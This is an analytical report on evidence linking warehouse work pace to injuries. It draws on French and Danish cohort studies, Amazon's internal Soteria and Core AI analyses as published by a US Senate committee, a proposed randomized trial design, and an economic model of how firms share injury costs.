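Testing whether pace leads to disorders, and not just to higher scores, requires following healthy people over time. *Risk factors for shoulder disorders among French workers* (Bodin, Garlantézec and colleagues, 2022) uses data from a study in the Loire region. Occupational physicians examined 3,710 randomly chosen employees between 2002 and 2005, and examined 1,611 of them again between 2007 and 2010. The analysis covers 1,320 people who had no shoulder disorder at the start. After 5.4 years on average, the physicians diagnosed one in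 86 of them (6.5%), based on recent pain and a physical test.

At the start of the study, workers answered two questions, on whether the automatic rate of a machine imposed their pace and whether the automatic movement of a product did. Those who said yes to either were counted as having a machine-set pace. Of these 184 people, 13 (7.1%) developed a shoulder disorder, compared with 6.4% of everyone else. The two rates are nearly the same, but with 13 cases in the machine-paced group, the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction.

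Physical load showed a clearer pattern. Of those who worked with their arms above shoulder height for at least two hours a day, 10.9% developed a shoulder disorder, compared with 6.0% of the others. Bodin and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates several relationships at once. People with a machine-set pace had a higher physical load (a coefficient of 0.21, on a scale where 1 is a perfect association), and those with a higher physical load were more likely to develop a shoulder disorder (0.20). The model had no direct path from pace to shoulder disorders. Multiplying the two coefficients gives a small indirect association of about 0.04.

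If a machine-set pace harms shoulders indirectly, by making arms work harder, comparing people whose arms work equally hard will hide that harm. An employer could conclude that a machine-set pace might do little damage if the job kept the physical load low. But the model can't prove that the harm happens this way, because Bodin and colleagues assumed the order of the causal links from earlier theory, and workers reported both their pace and their physical load in the same questionnaire.

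The model also linked a machine-set pace to less control over the work and less use of one's skills, and workers who used their skills less had a higher physical load. People whose pace depended on customers' demands, such as cashiers, reported more psychological pressure but also more control. A picker whose scanner displays each next location has a job more like the machine-paced one, even though each pick fills a customer's order.

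The study has two serious weaknesses. More than half of the original sample (56.6%) never had the second examination, with the heaviest losses among young, temporary and recently hired workers. The questions also covered only whether a machine set the pace, not how fast it was, so a slow conveyor and a fast one counted the same.

### Logged lifting and back pain in Denmark

Some warehouses do record how much weight workers handle. In the Danish retail warehouses studied by Bláfoss, Aagaard and colleagues (2024) in *Association of objectively measured lifting load with low-back pain, stress, and fatigue*, a digital system tells workers through a headset or a speaker in a vest what to pick next, and company records show how many kilograms each person handled each day. The researchers matched those records to text messages in which 85 workers rated their back pain from 0 to 10, before and after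 work, for 21 days.

The average load was 1,667 kg a day, and the highest was almost 10,000 kg. The table shows how much higher back pain was on days with heavier loads than on days with less than 500 kg, after adjusting for age, job title, earlier back pain and other differences.

| Lifted that day | Days recorded | Extra pain after work | Extra pain next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500–1,999 kg | 143 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
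| 2,000–3,499 kg | 118 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| 3,500–4,999 kg | 191 | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| 5,000 kg or more | 50 | 1.26 | 0.97 |

Bláfoss and colleagues take one point as the smallest difference that matters to a patient. Only the difference after the heaviest days clearly reached it, and even that had a margin of error running from about 0.5 to 2 points. Workers also reported more stress after those days, but not clearly more fatigue.

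The study measures pace only through load. A total of 5,000 kg could be 250 lifts of 20 kg or 1,000 lifts of 5 kg, and the lifting equation gives very different results for the two. Spread over the average working day of 7.7 hours, 5,000 kg comes to about 11 kg a minute. Under ideal conditions, a worker could lift a single 11 kg box every minute for a full shift and stay within the equation's limit. People nevertheless reported more pain, perhaps because real lifts are far from ideal or come in bursts. The records don't cover posture or reach, so they can't settle the question.

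Each person answered for three weeks, but Bláfoss and colleagues calculated that 78% of the variation in daily load was between workers and only 22% was between one worker's heavier and lighter days. The results therefore mostly compare people who usually lift a lot with people who usually lift little, and the two groups may differ in ways that the adjustments miss.

In the original plan, *Physical and psychosocial work environmental risk factors of low-back pain* (Bláfoss, Aagaard and Andersen, 2019), the researchers expected about 400 workers to answer the daily messages and planned to survey them again a year later. They hoped to identify a maximum safe daily load. Recruitment problems and the pandemic disrupted this plan, and the results from 85 people don't point to a threshold. Pain was already higher at 500 kg and barely changed between 2,000 and 5,000 kg.

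The study shows that a warehouse can calculate each worker's daily load from records it already keeps. The researchers suggest using those records to share heavy work more evenly. Workers would then have fewer very heavy days, though the total weight to be moved would stay the same.

### Piece-rate pay and delivery deadlines

Piece-rate pay uses money, rather than a machine or a threat, to make people work faster. *Performance pay and employee health*, the plan for a systematic review, describes several ways this could affect health. Workers may work faster or longer, which can lead to exhaustion, musculoskeletal disorders and accidents. In some jobs they may also take more physical risks. But such pay also usually raises income, which can improve health.

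Because these effects work in opposite directions, a worker's general health is a poor measure of whether piece rates are dangerous. Injuries are a better measure, since extra pay doesn't reduce the strain on a tendon during the shift.

There is little research on the question. *Associations between Wage System and Risk Factors for Musculoskeletal Disorders*, a study of Danish construction workers, describes only a few earlier studies of performance-based pay and health. In 1989, Vinet and colleagues reported that piece-rate workers used more stomach medication than hourly workers. A more recent study found more burnout among people on performance-based pay. Both results are consistent with such pay being stressful, but neither is about injuries.

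Piece-rate pay also takes different forms in construction. Danish builders often work in gangs of a single trade, such as bricklayers or carpenters, and their pay may depend on what the whole gang produces. If one member has a bad back and slows down, everyone earns less. That could push the injured person to carry on, or lead the others to take over the heavy lifting. A study that puts all piece-rate workers in one category can't distinguish these two outcomes.

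For delivery drivers, the main worry is crashes. A driver with 20 minutes for a ten-mile trip must average 30 miles an hour. If a queue at the depot takes up five of those minutes, the required average rises to 40. At 40 miles an hour the vehicle has 78% more kinetic energy than at 30, and the driver has less time to react. The driver may choose to arrive late instead, and is more likely to do so if there is no penalty for lateness.

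The pressure that former Amazon Flex drivers describe in their complaints is a good reason to suspect that tight deadlines cause crashes, but the complaints don't show how many. Counting crashes per driver wouldn't be enough, because busy drivers cover more miles, and tight delivery windows may be most common in dense cities and at peak hours, when the roads are more dangerous anyway. A convincing estimate would require comparing the same drivers' crashes per mile under tight and loose deadlines on similar roads.

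### Who is still there to be measured

All of these studies face the problem of selection effects, which are false patterns that arise because healthier or faster workers stay in demanding jobs, while injured ones slow down or leave. Researchers who visit a workplace meet the workers who have stayed.

A survey of current workers can make a more dangerous line look safer if injured workers have already quit. In an example with invented numbers, a fast line and a slow line each employ 100 people, and over a year the work injures 30 people on the fast line and ten on the slow one. The fast line is unbearable with a sore shoulder, so 25 of its 30 injured workers quit. On the slow line, two of the ten quit. The plant replaces everyone who leaves with a healthy newcomer. A researcher who then surveys both lines will find five people in pain on the fast line and eight on the slow one, even though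 the fast line caused three times as many injuries.

This can happen even if no one quits. If injured workers stay but slow down, the slowest workers will have the most injuries, and working fast will seem to prevent injury. If a supervisor moves injured workers to lighter jobs, those jobs will seem harmful.

Such a bias is likely in the poultry plants. Staff turnover at the seven plants that reported it averaged 86% in 2023 and 69% in 2024. About 70% of the workers surveyed remembered being in pain when they started the job, and nearly a quarter of those still were. Harris-Adamson and colleagues point out that the sample is missing people who had left because of pain or because they couldn't keep up. Their absence could explain why pain was no more common at high work rates, but it doesn't prove that work rate and pain are linked, since the figures would look much the same if they weren't.

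The risk scores are less vulnerable, because they describe the job more than the person's health. But the team measured force as a share of each worker's own strength, so if weaker people leave, the remaining workers' scores will be lower than a typical new hire's.

In the French study, the bias could have begun before the first examination, because Bodin and colleagues excluded 148 people who already had a shoulder disorder. They had to do this to count new cases, but some of those people may have been the workers a machine-set pace had harmed most quickly. The later loss of participants could have biased the result in either direction, depending on whether people left because they were hurt or because they had found a better job.

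Bláfoss and colleagues suspect that physically strong workers account for many of the days with the heaviest lifting in the Danish warehouses. If so, an average worker who lifted 5,000 kg might have had more pain than the results suggest.

| Study | Follows people over time? | What it measures | Likely effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poultry, Harris-Adamson and colleagues | No | Load on the hands; remembered pain | Could hide a link between pace and pain |
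| Pork, Harris-Adamson and colleagues | For load only, at two speeds | Load on the hands; remembered pain | Small for load, unknown for pain |
| France, Bodin and colleagues | Yes, for 5.4 years on average | Diagnosed shoulder disorders | Uncertain, may hide harm |
| Denmark, Bláfoss and colleagues | Yes, for 21 days | Logged lifting; daily pain | Probably understates the pain |

The firmest result comes from the pork experiment, which found that the same person's hands bear more load when handling more items a minute. There is moderately good evidence that heavier loads lead to pain or disorders, but it comes from different people in different jobs. Only the French researchers followed workers from an imposed pace to a diagnosis, and they had 13 cases. None of the four studies counts the recordable injuries in employers' logs. A company that tracks every scan could link each worker's rate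 to later injuries and include people who quit in the analysis. Amazon has studied the question internally.

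## What Amazon's data show about speed and injury

In the spring of 2020, injuries in Amazon's North American warehouses fell about 40% below their level a year earlier, and the company set up a research team to find out why. The team, called Project Soteria, analysed data on about 423,000 workers over 28 weeks and tested 42 variables, including work rates, the weight people lifted, disciplinary warnings and time off. In 2022 Amazon asked a second internal team, Core AI, to check Soteria's work on pace, and that team found that faster workers had fewer injuries.

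The dispute became widely known through an investigation by the US Senate's Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions (HELP), then chaired by Bernie Sanders. The HELP majority staff's report, *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), argues that Amazon knew its pace was injuring people and rejected remedies that might slow the work. Amazon disputes nearly all of the report. The committee's *Appendix C* reproduces many of Amazon's internal documents, so readers can check what each team measured.

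### Too many changes at once

Amazon changed a great deal in eight weeks.

| Date in 2020 | Change |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Unlimited unpaid time off, until 30 April |
| Early March | No monitoring of work rates |
| 15 March | Extra pay of $2 an hour |
| 18 March | No warnings for low speed or poor quality |
| 1 April | Social distancing rules |
| 14 April | On-site first-aid clinics close, and their staff go to workstations instead |
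| 1 May | More voluntary time off |

The Soteria team used a statistical model to estimate how much each change had contributed. Unlimited unpaid time off had the largest estimated effect, followed by the closure of the clinics and the suspension of warnings. The team estimated that introducing unlimited time off and suspending the warnings before the pandemic measures began would have cut the probability of an injury by 42%.

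The effects of changes made so close together are hard to separate. The team acknowledged that its estimates were volatile because many of its variables moved together. It repeated the calculation on at least 100 random resamplings of the data, which shows how unstable the estimates are but can't separate the effects of policies that began within days of each other. The workforce was also changing, with workers aged 18 to 24 going from 23% of the total in January to about 32% from April.

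Closing the clinics may have reduced reports more than injuries. From mid-April, a worker in pain had to have medical staff called to the workstation, with little privacy, and the team suspected that people stopped mentioning minor discomfort. Consistent with that, the share of injury cases in the team's data in which a worker with a non-urgent injury insisted on seeing a doctor the same day rose from 7.6% before the closure to 9.9% afterwards. If the number of such workers stayed the same and only minor reports disappeared, total reports would have dropped by about 23%.

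The rate of recordable injuries fell 25%, from 7.2 per 100 full-time workers a year in the first 11 weeks of 2020 to 5.4 in the next 29 weeks. This drop is harder to explain away because recordable injuries need more than first aid, so at least some of the improvement was probably real.

Sites in another part of Amazon's network offer a rough comparison. They had no attendance or rate policies that could lead to dismissal, so suspending such policies should have made little difference there, yet injuries fell by about 20%. If the same background causes also reduced injuries in the main warehouses by 20%, that leaves a further drop of 25% (0.6 ÷ 0.8 = 0.75) that the suspension could explain. The clinic closures didn't affect the comparison sites either, so part of that 25% may be under-reporting in the main warehouses.

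The best evidence for Soteria's view comes from early May. Amazon ended unlimited time off on 30 April, and injury rates rose soon afterwards, though not to their old level. This partial reversal is more convincing than the earlier fall alone. But by then managers were also issuing more warnings for attendance and behaviour, so either change could have caused the rise.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of pace on injuries. The Senate HELP Committee lists work rate among the factors most strongly linked to injury, along with customer demand and the total weight a worker lifted. But the Soteria team claimed to have measured causal effects only for the policies, and it described its other results, including the one for work rate, as associations.

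### Warnings and time off

At Amazon's robotic warehouses, the chance of injury was 0.51% for workers without a warning. It was 1.02% for those with a first written warning for low speed, and 1.2% for those with a second or final one.

This doubling comes from an unadjusted comparison of two groups, so it doesn't show that the warning caused the injuries. Amazon's system flagged the slowest 5% of workers, and a picker with a sore shoulder is likely to be among them. The sore shoulder would then lead to both the warning and the injury report. New workers may also be slower and more easily hurt.

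Warnings for poor quality were associated with almost the same increase, to 1.1%. Faster work can't easily explain this, because a manager who warns someone about mistakes normally wants them to slow down. The Soteria team thought warnings probably did harm through stress and the fear of dismissal, not by changing people's speed. Workers told the Senate HELP Committee that fear made them hurry. These explanations could both be true, but Amazon's data show only the link between warnings and injuries, which could also exist because the workers who received warnings were already more likely to be injured.

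The team reported that every 15 extra hours of flexible time went with a 15% lower likelihood of a reported injury. That figure comes from a regression that the team itself labelled as not causal, and it combines five hours each of unpaid time off, paid personal time and vacation. In the regression, five more hours of vacation went with 11% lower odds of injury, compared with 5% for five hours of paid personal time and less than 0.5% for five hours of unpaid time off.

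Vacation hours usually build up with service, and experienced workers are hurt less often. The regression adjusts for length of service, but it assumes that risk falls at a steady rate over time. If most of new workers' extra risk comes in their first few weeks, some of the benefit of experience will look like a benefit of vacation.

Workers can also use up their time off because they are in pain. The Soteria team suggested that extra unpaid time lets people stay at home when they feel unwell or sore, though the team couldn't tell from its data why people took it. If many workers use their hours to rest an injury before they report it, a low balance of time off will appear to predict injuries that had already begun.

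The team also forecast that cutting the unpaid time-off allowance from 40 hours a quarter to 26 would raise reported injuries by 25%. The regression's coefficient implies an increase of only about 1%, even if every worker's balance fell by the full 14 hours. The larger forecast presumably came from a different model, and such a wide gap is a reason to distrust both numbers until someone tests the policy.

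### What management did with the proposals

Amazon's leaders turned down Soteria's first recommendations and asked for more detailed ones that would not hurt productivity or delivery times. (The team responded partly by calculating how far rates could rise without adding injuries.)

| Proposal | What Amazon did |
|---|---|
| Keep speed warnings suspended while testing the effect of turning them on and off | Refused, and resumed warnings in October 2020 |
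| Test several levels of unpaid time off | Refused |
| Grant unpaid time off weekly instead of quarterly | Approved it for 2021 |
| Warn the slowest 3% instead of the slowest 5% | Adopted it in October 2020, later went back to 5% |
| Rotate pickers into other jobs | Tested it at one warehouse in 2021 |
| Leave 10 to 15 seconds between robot-carried racks | Dropped the planned pilot after Core AI's review |

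Amazon says it never used Soteria, which is hard to reconcile with the approval of weekly time off and the temporary move to 3%. The Senate HELP Committee says Amazon gave no evidence that it carried out any of the recommendations, although the approval appears in the committee's own appendix.

Soteria's team had asked to vary discipline and time off, but the leadership refused (first two rows). Switching warnings on and off, or varying time off between sites, would have come close to an experiment. An Amazon economist later testified that Soteria should have looked for variation in pace that didn't depend on the workers themselves.

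The rotation pilot, at the centre in Kent, Washington, produced the largest reported effect. From April 2021, managers tried to limit each person's picking to about three-quarters of a shift. Over 11 weeks, the rate of musculoskeletal disorders was half that of the first 13 weeks of the year, while the rate across Amazon's other robotic warehouses barely changed. Amazon's analysts calculated that a difference this large would arise by chance less than 3% of the time.

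One warehouse is weak evidence, regardless of the calculation's result. The analysts' own ranking, published by the Senate HELP Committee, lists five other warehouses where the rate fell by more than half over the same weeks and six where it more than doubled. None of them was in the pilot, so swings of this size evidently happen for other reasons.

Pickers in Kent also slowed from about 300 items an hour to 260, so the effect of rotation can't be separated from that of a slower pace. The analysts attributed the slowdown to fuller shelves, new hires and people learning unfamiliar jobs. Experienced pickers' unadjusted rate fell from 304 an hour in early March to 277 in early July. The Senate HELP Committee writes that workers' actual rates were higher by the end than at the start, but that is true only for experienced pickers, and only after an adjustment for fuller shelves.

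### Core AI's counter-analysis

In Amazon's robotic warehouses, racks often reach a worker's station back to back. In 2022 the Soteria team proposed a gap of 10 to 15 seconds before each new rack arrived. Amazon's head of workplace safety had already asked Core AI, a group of economists, engineers and applied scientists, to review the Soteria project, and then wanted an independent analysis of pace and recordable injuries.

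Core AI had records from 58 warehouses between May 2020 and March 2022, covering about 10 million person-days of picking and 14 million of stowing. It compared the number of items each person handled per hour with recordable injuries on the same day, adjusting for age, sex, length of service, warehouse and time of year. Faster work was associated with fewer injuries. Someone handling 250 items an hour had nearly half the daily injury rate of someone handling 100.

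Core AI suggested the reason was "frailty", its term for a person's intrinsic likelihood of injury. Less skilled workers might be slower and more easily hurt. Statisticians routinely use the word for hidden differences in risk, but the Senate HELP Committee objected that using it blamed workers, when the purpose of ergonomics is to fit the job to the person.

Frailty is a selection effect, so if it explains why faster workers are injured less often, that pattern can't show what would happen to the same worker at a different pace. An example with invented numbers shows how a higher pace can injure more people even when faster workers are always safer than slower ones.

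| | Stronger workers, items an hour | Injuries per 100 | Weaker workers, items an hour | Injuries per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old target | 250 | 4 | 150 | 8 |
| Higher target | 300 | 5 | 180 | 10 |

At either target, the faster group has half as many injuries as the slower one. Raising the target still adds injuries in both groups.

Core AI itself advised against reading its result as causal, and said nobody could conclude from the data that Amazon could safely raise rates. Amazon now calls Soteria "debunked", which goes well beyond what Core AI wrote. Core AI's report also assessed only Soteria's later work on pace, not its 2020 recommendations on warnings and time off, though one of Core AI's economists later testified that he disagreed with Soteria about the effect of suspending warnings.

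Workers who slow down because they are injured would produce the same pattern. A worker in Pennsylvania told the Senate HELP Committee that he used to pick 212 items an hour and could manage only 55 after hurting his shoulder. If Amazon logs an injury like his on a slow day, same-day data will link it to slow work. Core AI's data had no identifiers linking a worker's records from day to day, so its analysts couldn't see how fast anyone had been working a week or a month earlier. That earlier pace is what matters for disorders that build up over months. Amazon apparently had the data to check this, because Soteria's team had examined workers' rates over the 45 days before a musculoskeletal disorder.

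Core AI's best attempt to control for frailty used unexpectedly busy and quiet days. When a warehouse is busier than planned, strong and weak workers alike have to speed up. The analysts predicted each warehouse's daily output from its staffing and hours, then picked the days when output was furthest above or below the prediction. Pickers handled about 20 more items an hour than usual on the busy days and about 29 fewer on the quiet days.

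Measured this way, fast work no longer looked much safer than slower work. Slowing pickers by ten items an hour was associated with 0.14 more recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers a year, with a margin of error from 0.31 fewer to 0.58 more. That range is too wide to show that pace is harmless. If the effect grows in proportion, slowing pickers by 50 items an hour could mean between 1.6 fewer injuries and 2.9 more. A fall of 1.6 would be more than a quarter of the recordable rate of 5.4 that Amazon reported for most of 2020.

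This method has its own weaknesses. It can miss the effect of pace on injuries that develop gradually, because a shoulder that wears out over a year may not give out on the busiest day. Core AI also did not adjust for the weight of items, so a warehouse may beat its predicted output on a day when the items are small and the work is lighter.

Core AI also had no data on the rates that Amazon required, only on the rates people reached. Two pickers who both handled 200 items an hour would count as equally fast in its data, even if one had a target of 180 and the other a target of 250. Core AI noted that people with high targets might rush and get hurt more often per item, but it couldn't test that without data on the required rates, which are the part that an algorithmic manager controls.

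Longer gaps between racks were associated with fewer injuries among pickers but more among stowers. For a 15-second gap, the coefficients imply about 0.3 fewer recordable injuries per 100 full-time pickers a year and about 0.3 more per 100 stowers. Core AI warned that these gaps had not been imposed, and that the proposed fixed minimum might have different effects. It recommended against the experiment, and Amazon dropped the pilot. A trial limited to pickers would have fitted the evidence better.

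Core AI suggested testing more paid breaks or more flexible unpaid time off instead, which was close to what the Soteria team had wanted in 2020. But the trial Amazon approved in 2023 tested holding short safety meetings every two weeks instead of every four for people in their first six months. Amazon concluded that the extra meetings reduced recordable musculoskeletal disorders.

### Why robotic warehouses look different

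Amazon's Business Intelligence team compared monthly injury rates with productivity from January 2017 to April 2022. In robotic warehouses, the correlation between recordable injuries and throughput per hour was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In the three other kinds of warehouse, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.28.

The comparison uses 64 monthly figures without adjustments, so it can't show what caused the link. In December, for example, work is faster, but there are also many new workers, who are hurt more often. An Amazon witness similarly said the analysis ignored changes over time and in how long workers had been employed. The team couldn't explain why the pattern appeared only in the robotic warehouses.

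Research by Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran suggests a possible reason. According to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer*, they found 40% fewer severe injuries in Amazon's robotic centres than in traditional ones, but 77% more non-severe injuries. Severe injuries, such as broken bones, were those that kept people off work. Non-severe injuries included sprains and repetitive-motion problems, which often put people on lighter duties. In online posts, workers described the robotic centres as less exhausting but more repetitive, with pick rates two to three times as high in some cases.

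Whether robots reduce total injuries depends on the initial mix of severe and non-severe ones. If a traditional centre has 100 of each, these percentages give 60 severe and 177 non-severe injuries, or 237 instead of 200. The total falls only where severe injuries outnumber non-severe ones by almost two to one.

Robotic centres may differ from older ones in size, stock and staff, which could explain part of the contrast. But the increase in non-severe injuries was sharpest at busy times such as Prime Day and the winter holidays, when the pace changes but the buildings don't. This timing is therefore better evidence that pace matters than the average difference between centres. It isn't conclusive, because temporary workers also arrive at busy times.

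### Amazon's reply and its injury rates

In response to the Senate report, Amazon argued that if speed caused injuries, injuries would have risen as its deliveries got faster. It says that between 2019 and 2023, its US rate of recordable injuries fell by 28% and its rate of injuries that made workers miss at least a day of work fell by 75%. It says deliveries got faster because it keeps goods closer to customers and has cut the number of steps in delivering them. It also cites a Washington State ruling that regulators had not shown its pace of work to be hazardous.

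If Amazon is right about why deliveries got faster, delivery speed is a poor measure of work rates. A parcel can arrive a day sooner because it travels fewer miles, even if the picker works at the same pace. The fall in recorded injuries is good news, but it doesn't show whether a lower work rate would have reduced injuries further.

Between 2019 and 2023, Amazon's rate of recordable injuries fell by 28%, while its rate of lost-time injuries fell by 75%. If more than 37 of every 100 recordable injuries in 2019 cost a day of work, the drop in those cases was larger than the total drop, and the rate of other recordable injuries must have risen. That would resemble the pattern in robotic centres, but robots alone are an unlikely explanation, because those centres' share of hours in Amazon's main US warehouses rose only from 49% in 2019 to 53% in early 2022. A company can also reduce lost-time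 injuries by finding light duties for injured workers who would once have stayed at home.

How Amazon compares with other firms depends on the benchmark.

| 2023 comparison | Made by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon warehouses with the warehousing average | Senate HELP Committee | Over 30% more injuries |
| Amazon warehouses with all other warehouses | Senate HELP Committee | Nearly twice the risk |
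| Amazon's delivery operations with the courier average | Amazon | 6.3 recordable injuries per 100 workers, against 9.7 |

The first two results differ because the average includes Amazon, which employs a little more than a third of US warehouse workers. If Amazon had nine injuries per 100 workers and its competitors had five, the average would be about 6.4. Amazon's rate would then be 40% above the average but 80% above its competitors' rate.

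Amazon prefers to compare its warehouses' injury rate with the average for employers with more than 1,000 staff, because the buildings it includes have 1,400 workers on average. The Senate HELP Committee considers this misleading. Amazon has a reasonable case for comparing buildings of similar size, but it probably makes up much of that category itself, which would pull the average towards its own rate. A comparison with large warehouses run by other companies would be fairer, but it still wouldn't isolate the effect of pace, because firms also differ in what they sell, how much they automate and how fully they record injuries.

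### An experiment that could settle it

Soteria's team proposed a randomized trial, and Core AI wrote that only a carefully designed experiment could credibly measure the effect of pace. For Project Elderwand, Amazon's ergonomists also planned an experiment that would limit picking at 25 warehouses for four months.

A trial would need to vary pace and discipline separately, since Soteria's team attributed the harm from warnings to stress. Amazon could randomly assign whole warehouses to four groups.

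| | Speed warnings as usual | No speed warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Required rate as usual | Group A | Group B |
| Required rate 20% lower | Group C | Group D |

Comparing group A with group C would show the effect of a lower target, and comparing A with B would show the effect of removing the threat. Group D would show whether making both changes does more than making either alone. With enough warehouses, random assignment would give each group a similar mix of strong and weak workers, so frailty could not explain a difference between the groups.

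The trial should follow everyone who was working at the start, including people who quit, and people hired later. Examiners from outside Amazon should look for musculoskeletal disorders, because a change in discipline may alter how willing people are to report pain. The records should include the weight of items as well as their number. Four months would probably be too short for disorders that take years to develop. The trial might also need more warehouses than Amazon planned for, because in Amazon's own simulations, a trial with 20 treated warehouses had only a 60% chance of detecting a 20% reduction in five months.

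The researchers should count injuries per million items as well as per worker. If pickers handle 20% fewer items an hour, the same orders take 25% more hours of work. If the injury rate per hour falls by 10%, each picker is safer, but total injuries rise by 12.5% (1.25 × 0.9 = 1.125) because more people are doing the picking. The total falls only if the hourly injury rate falls by more than 20%.

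## Why the firm that sets the pace does not pay for the injuries

Amazon could use a well-designed trial to learn how many injuries a lower quota would prevent. It might still keep the quota where it is, because it would bear the whole cost of lost output but receive only part of the saving from fewer injuries. A simple economic model shows how this split can raise the pace.

### The pace a firm chooses

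Let q be the work rate in items an hour. B(q) is what the firm gains from one worker's shift at that rate, before any injury costs. H(q) is the total cost of the injuries the rate causes, whoever pays. The firm's cost share, s, is the fraction of H(q) that it pays, from 0 to 1.

The firm gains from raising the rate as long as one more item an hour brings in more than it adds to the firm's own injury bill. If B′ and H′ are the changes in B and H from one more item an hour, the firm stops where

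B′(q) = s × H′(q).

The best pace for everyone counts all the injury costs, so it satisfies

B′(q) = H′(q).

Suppose, with invented numbers in dollars per shift, that B′ = 0.9 − 0.003q and H′ = 0.001q. The gain from each extra item, B′, shrinks as the rate rises, because hurried workers make more mistakes and the packing stations fill up. The harm from each extra item, H′, grows because workers have less time to recover. The firm then chooses q = 0.9 ÷ (0.003 + 0.001s).

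| Firm's cost share (s) | Items an hour | Firm's gain before injury costs | Total injury cost | Gain minus injury cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | $126.56 | $25.31 | $101.25 |
| 0.5 | 257 | $132.24 | $33.06 | $99.18 |
| 0.2 | 281 | $134.47 | $39.55 | $94.92 |
| 0 | 300 | $135.00 | $45.00 | $90.00 |

A firm that pays a fifth of injury costs sets a pace 25% above the best overall pace of 225 items an hour. Slowing to 225 would cost the firm $7.91 a shift in output and prevent $14.24 in injury costs, but the firm would save only $2.85 of that. It therefore keeps the faster pace, even though slowing down would leave everyone together $6.33 a shift better off. A firm that pays none of the injury costs still stops at 300 items an hour, because going faster brings in no more money.

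The size of the gap depends on how steeply injuries rise with pace. If H′ were three times as large, the best pace would be 150 items an hour, and a firm paying a fifth of the cost would choose 250. If a faster pace caused no injuries, the best pace would be 300, and the firm would choose it whatever its share of the cost. Core AI's estimates for Amazon were too imprecise to rule out either a real effect or no effect, so nobody can yet calculate this gap for an actual warehouse.

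The model also makes two important simplifications. It includes customers' benefit from fast delivery only up to the amount they pay the firm for it. It covers a single shift, so it leaves out injuries on the extra shifts that a slower warehouse needs to fill the same orders.

### Estimating the firm's share

Most US employers buy workers' compensation insurance, which pays injured employees regardless of fault. In return, employees give up the right to sue their employers (Congressional Research Service, *Workers' Compensation*, 2016). The fraction of the total cost of injuries that this insurance pays is a first estimate of s.

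*Economic Burden of Occupational Injury and Illness in the United States* (Leigh, 2011) estimates the total cost for 2007 at about $250 billion, with $67 billion in medical care and $183 billion in lost earnings, fringe benefits and work at home, such as cooking and raising children. *Workers’ Compensation Benefits and Shifting Costs for Occupational Injury and Illness* (Leigh and Marcin, 2012) estimates who paid.

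| Who paid | Medical costs | Lost earnings, benefits and home work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' compensation | 44.5% | 12.0% | 20.7% |
| Workers and their families | 8.7% | 65.2% | 50.0% |
| Other private insurance | 21.2% | 10.2% | 13.2% |
| Governments | 25.6% | 12.6% | 16.1% |

Leigh and Marcin conclude that premiums are "too low" to signal to firms what injuries really cost.

The 21% figure depends heavily on one assumption. The estimate of benefits uses the injuries that employers reported, but the estimate of total cost assumes that 40% of all injuries went unreported. Assuming the cost of non-fatal cases rises in proportion to their number, the insurance share would be about 26% if 20% of injuries went unreported and about 15% if 60% did. The total also includes $46 billion for fatal diseases such as cancer, most of which have little to do with the pace of work. Leaving those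 out raises the share to about 25%.

Employers also bear some costs outside the insurance system, such as those of disrupted shifts and of hiring and training replacements. Leigh and Marcin's breakdown doesn't list these separately, so the employer's true share could be higher. But the total leaves out pain, and including it would lower that share.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, estimates that new injuries and illnesses from work cost £24.6 billion in 2024/25, a figure that includes the cost of pain. Individuals bore £14.5 billion of this (59%), the government £5.4 billion (22%) and employers £4.6 billion (19%).

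The British employers' share is close to the US figure, but it counts pain, grief and lost quality of life as costs, and the US figure does not. HSE's *Costs to Britain of workplace fatalities and self-reported injuries and ill health* (2025), which gives more detail for the previous year, values these losses at £12.7 billion out of £22.9 billion. Employers paid about 42% of the remaining financial cost. If these losses were as large relative to financial costs in the United States as in Britain, including them would cut the US share from 21% to about 9%.

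In the invented example, a cost share of 42% gives a pace of 263 items an hour and one of 9% gives 291, both well above 225. The value of pain is the least certain part of the calculation, because HSE bases it on what people would pay for a small reduction in risk. But a total that leaves out pain is surely too low.

The American figures are also old. US employers reported fewer injuries and illnesses in 2025 than in any year for more than two decades, according to Claims Journal's *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries, Illnesses Fell to Lowest Level Since 2003* (2026). That would change the total cost more than the employer's share of it, which depends largely on who qualifies for benefits and how generous they are. The Congressional Research Service described concerns that states had been cutting benefits or making them harder to obtain, which would lower the employer's share.

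These estimates are averages, but a firm deciding whether to speed up needs to know what it would pay for the *next* injury. A premium that stays the same when injuries rise gives the firm no reason to slow down, however large it is. A firm that insures itself pays each successful claim directly. Such firms paid about a quarter of US workers' compensation benefits in 2007. What they pay for injuries depends mainly on how many lead to a claim and how much of the loss each claim covers.

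Weak evidence suggests that the employer's share of injury costs affects safety. *It may cost an arm and a leg*, a comparison of US states, found lower rates of fatal work injuries from 2015 to 2017 where minimum wages and workers' compensation benefits were higher. The comparison can't show that the benefits made employers more careful, because the states with higher benefits may also have had fewer dangerous industries.

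### How the rest of the bill leaves the firm

Employers pay no benefits on **unfiled claims**. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) found that many injured workers never apply because they feel insecure in their jobs, fear retaliation or don't know they are entitled to benefits, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Workplace injury, illness costs being foisted on workers, government, OSHA's Michaels says*. Leigh cites research showing that compensation records missed between 23% and 53% of non-fatal injuries that received medical care.

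If a picker with a sore back sees a family doctor and doesn't mention work, the picker's health insurer or a public programme pays the bill. Leigh and Marcin estimate that Medicare and Medicaid, the US programmes for older and poorer people, paid $12.6 billion of the medical costs of work injuries and illnesses in 2007. Even a worker who files a claim gets no wage benefits for taking two days off to rest, because every state has a waiting period of three to seven days before those benefits begin.

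Slow-onset disorders are harder to trace to a job than a broken wrist. A worn shoulder could come from this warehouse, the previous one, a sport or ageing, and often comes from several of these. The official figures miss many of these cases. Leigh's main total leaves out osteoarthritis, a joint disease that can appear years after a knee or hip injury, partly because employers' logs record few or no cases. HSE's estimate leaves out future illness caused by today's working conditions. Both estimates therefore probably overstate the share that employers pay for damage that builds up slowly, the kind a high work rate is most likely to cause.

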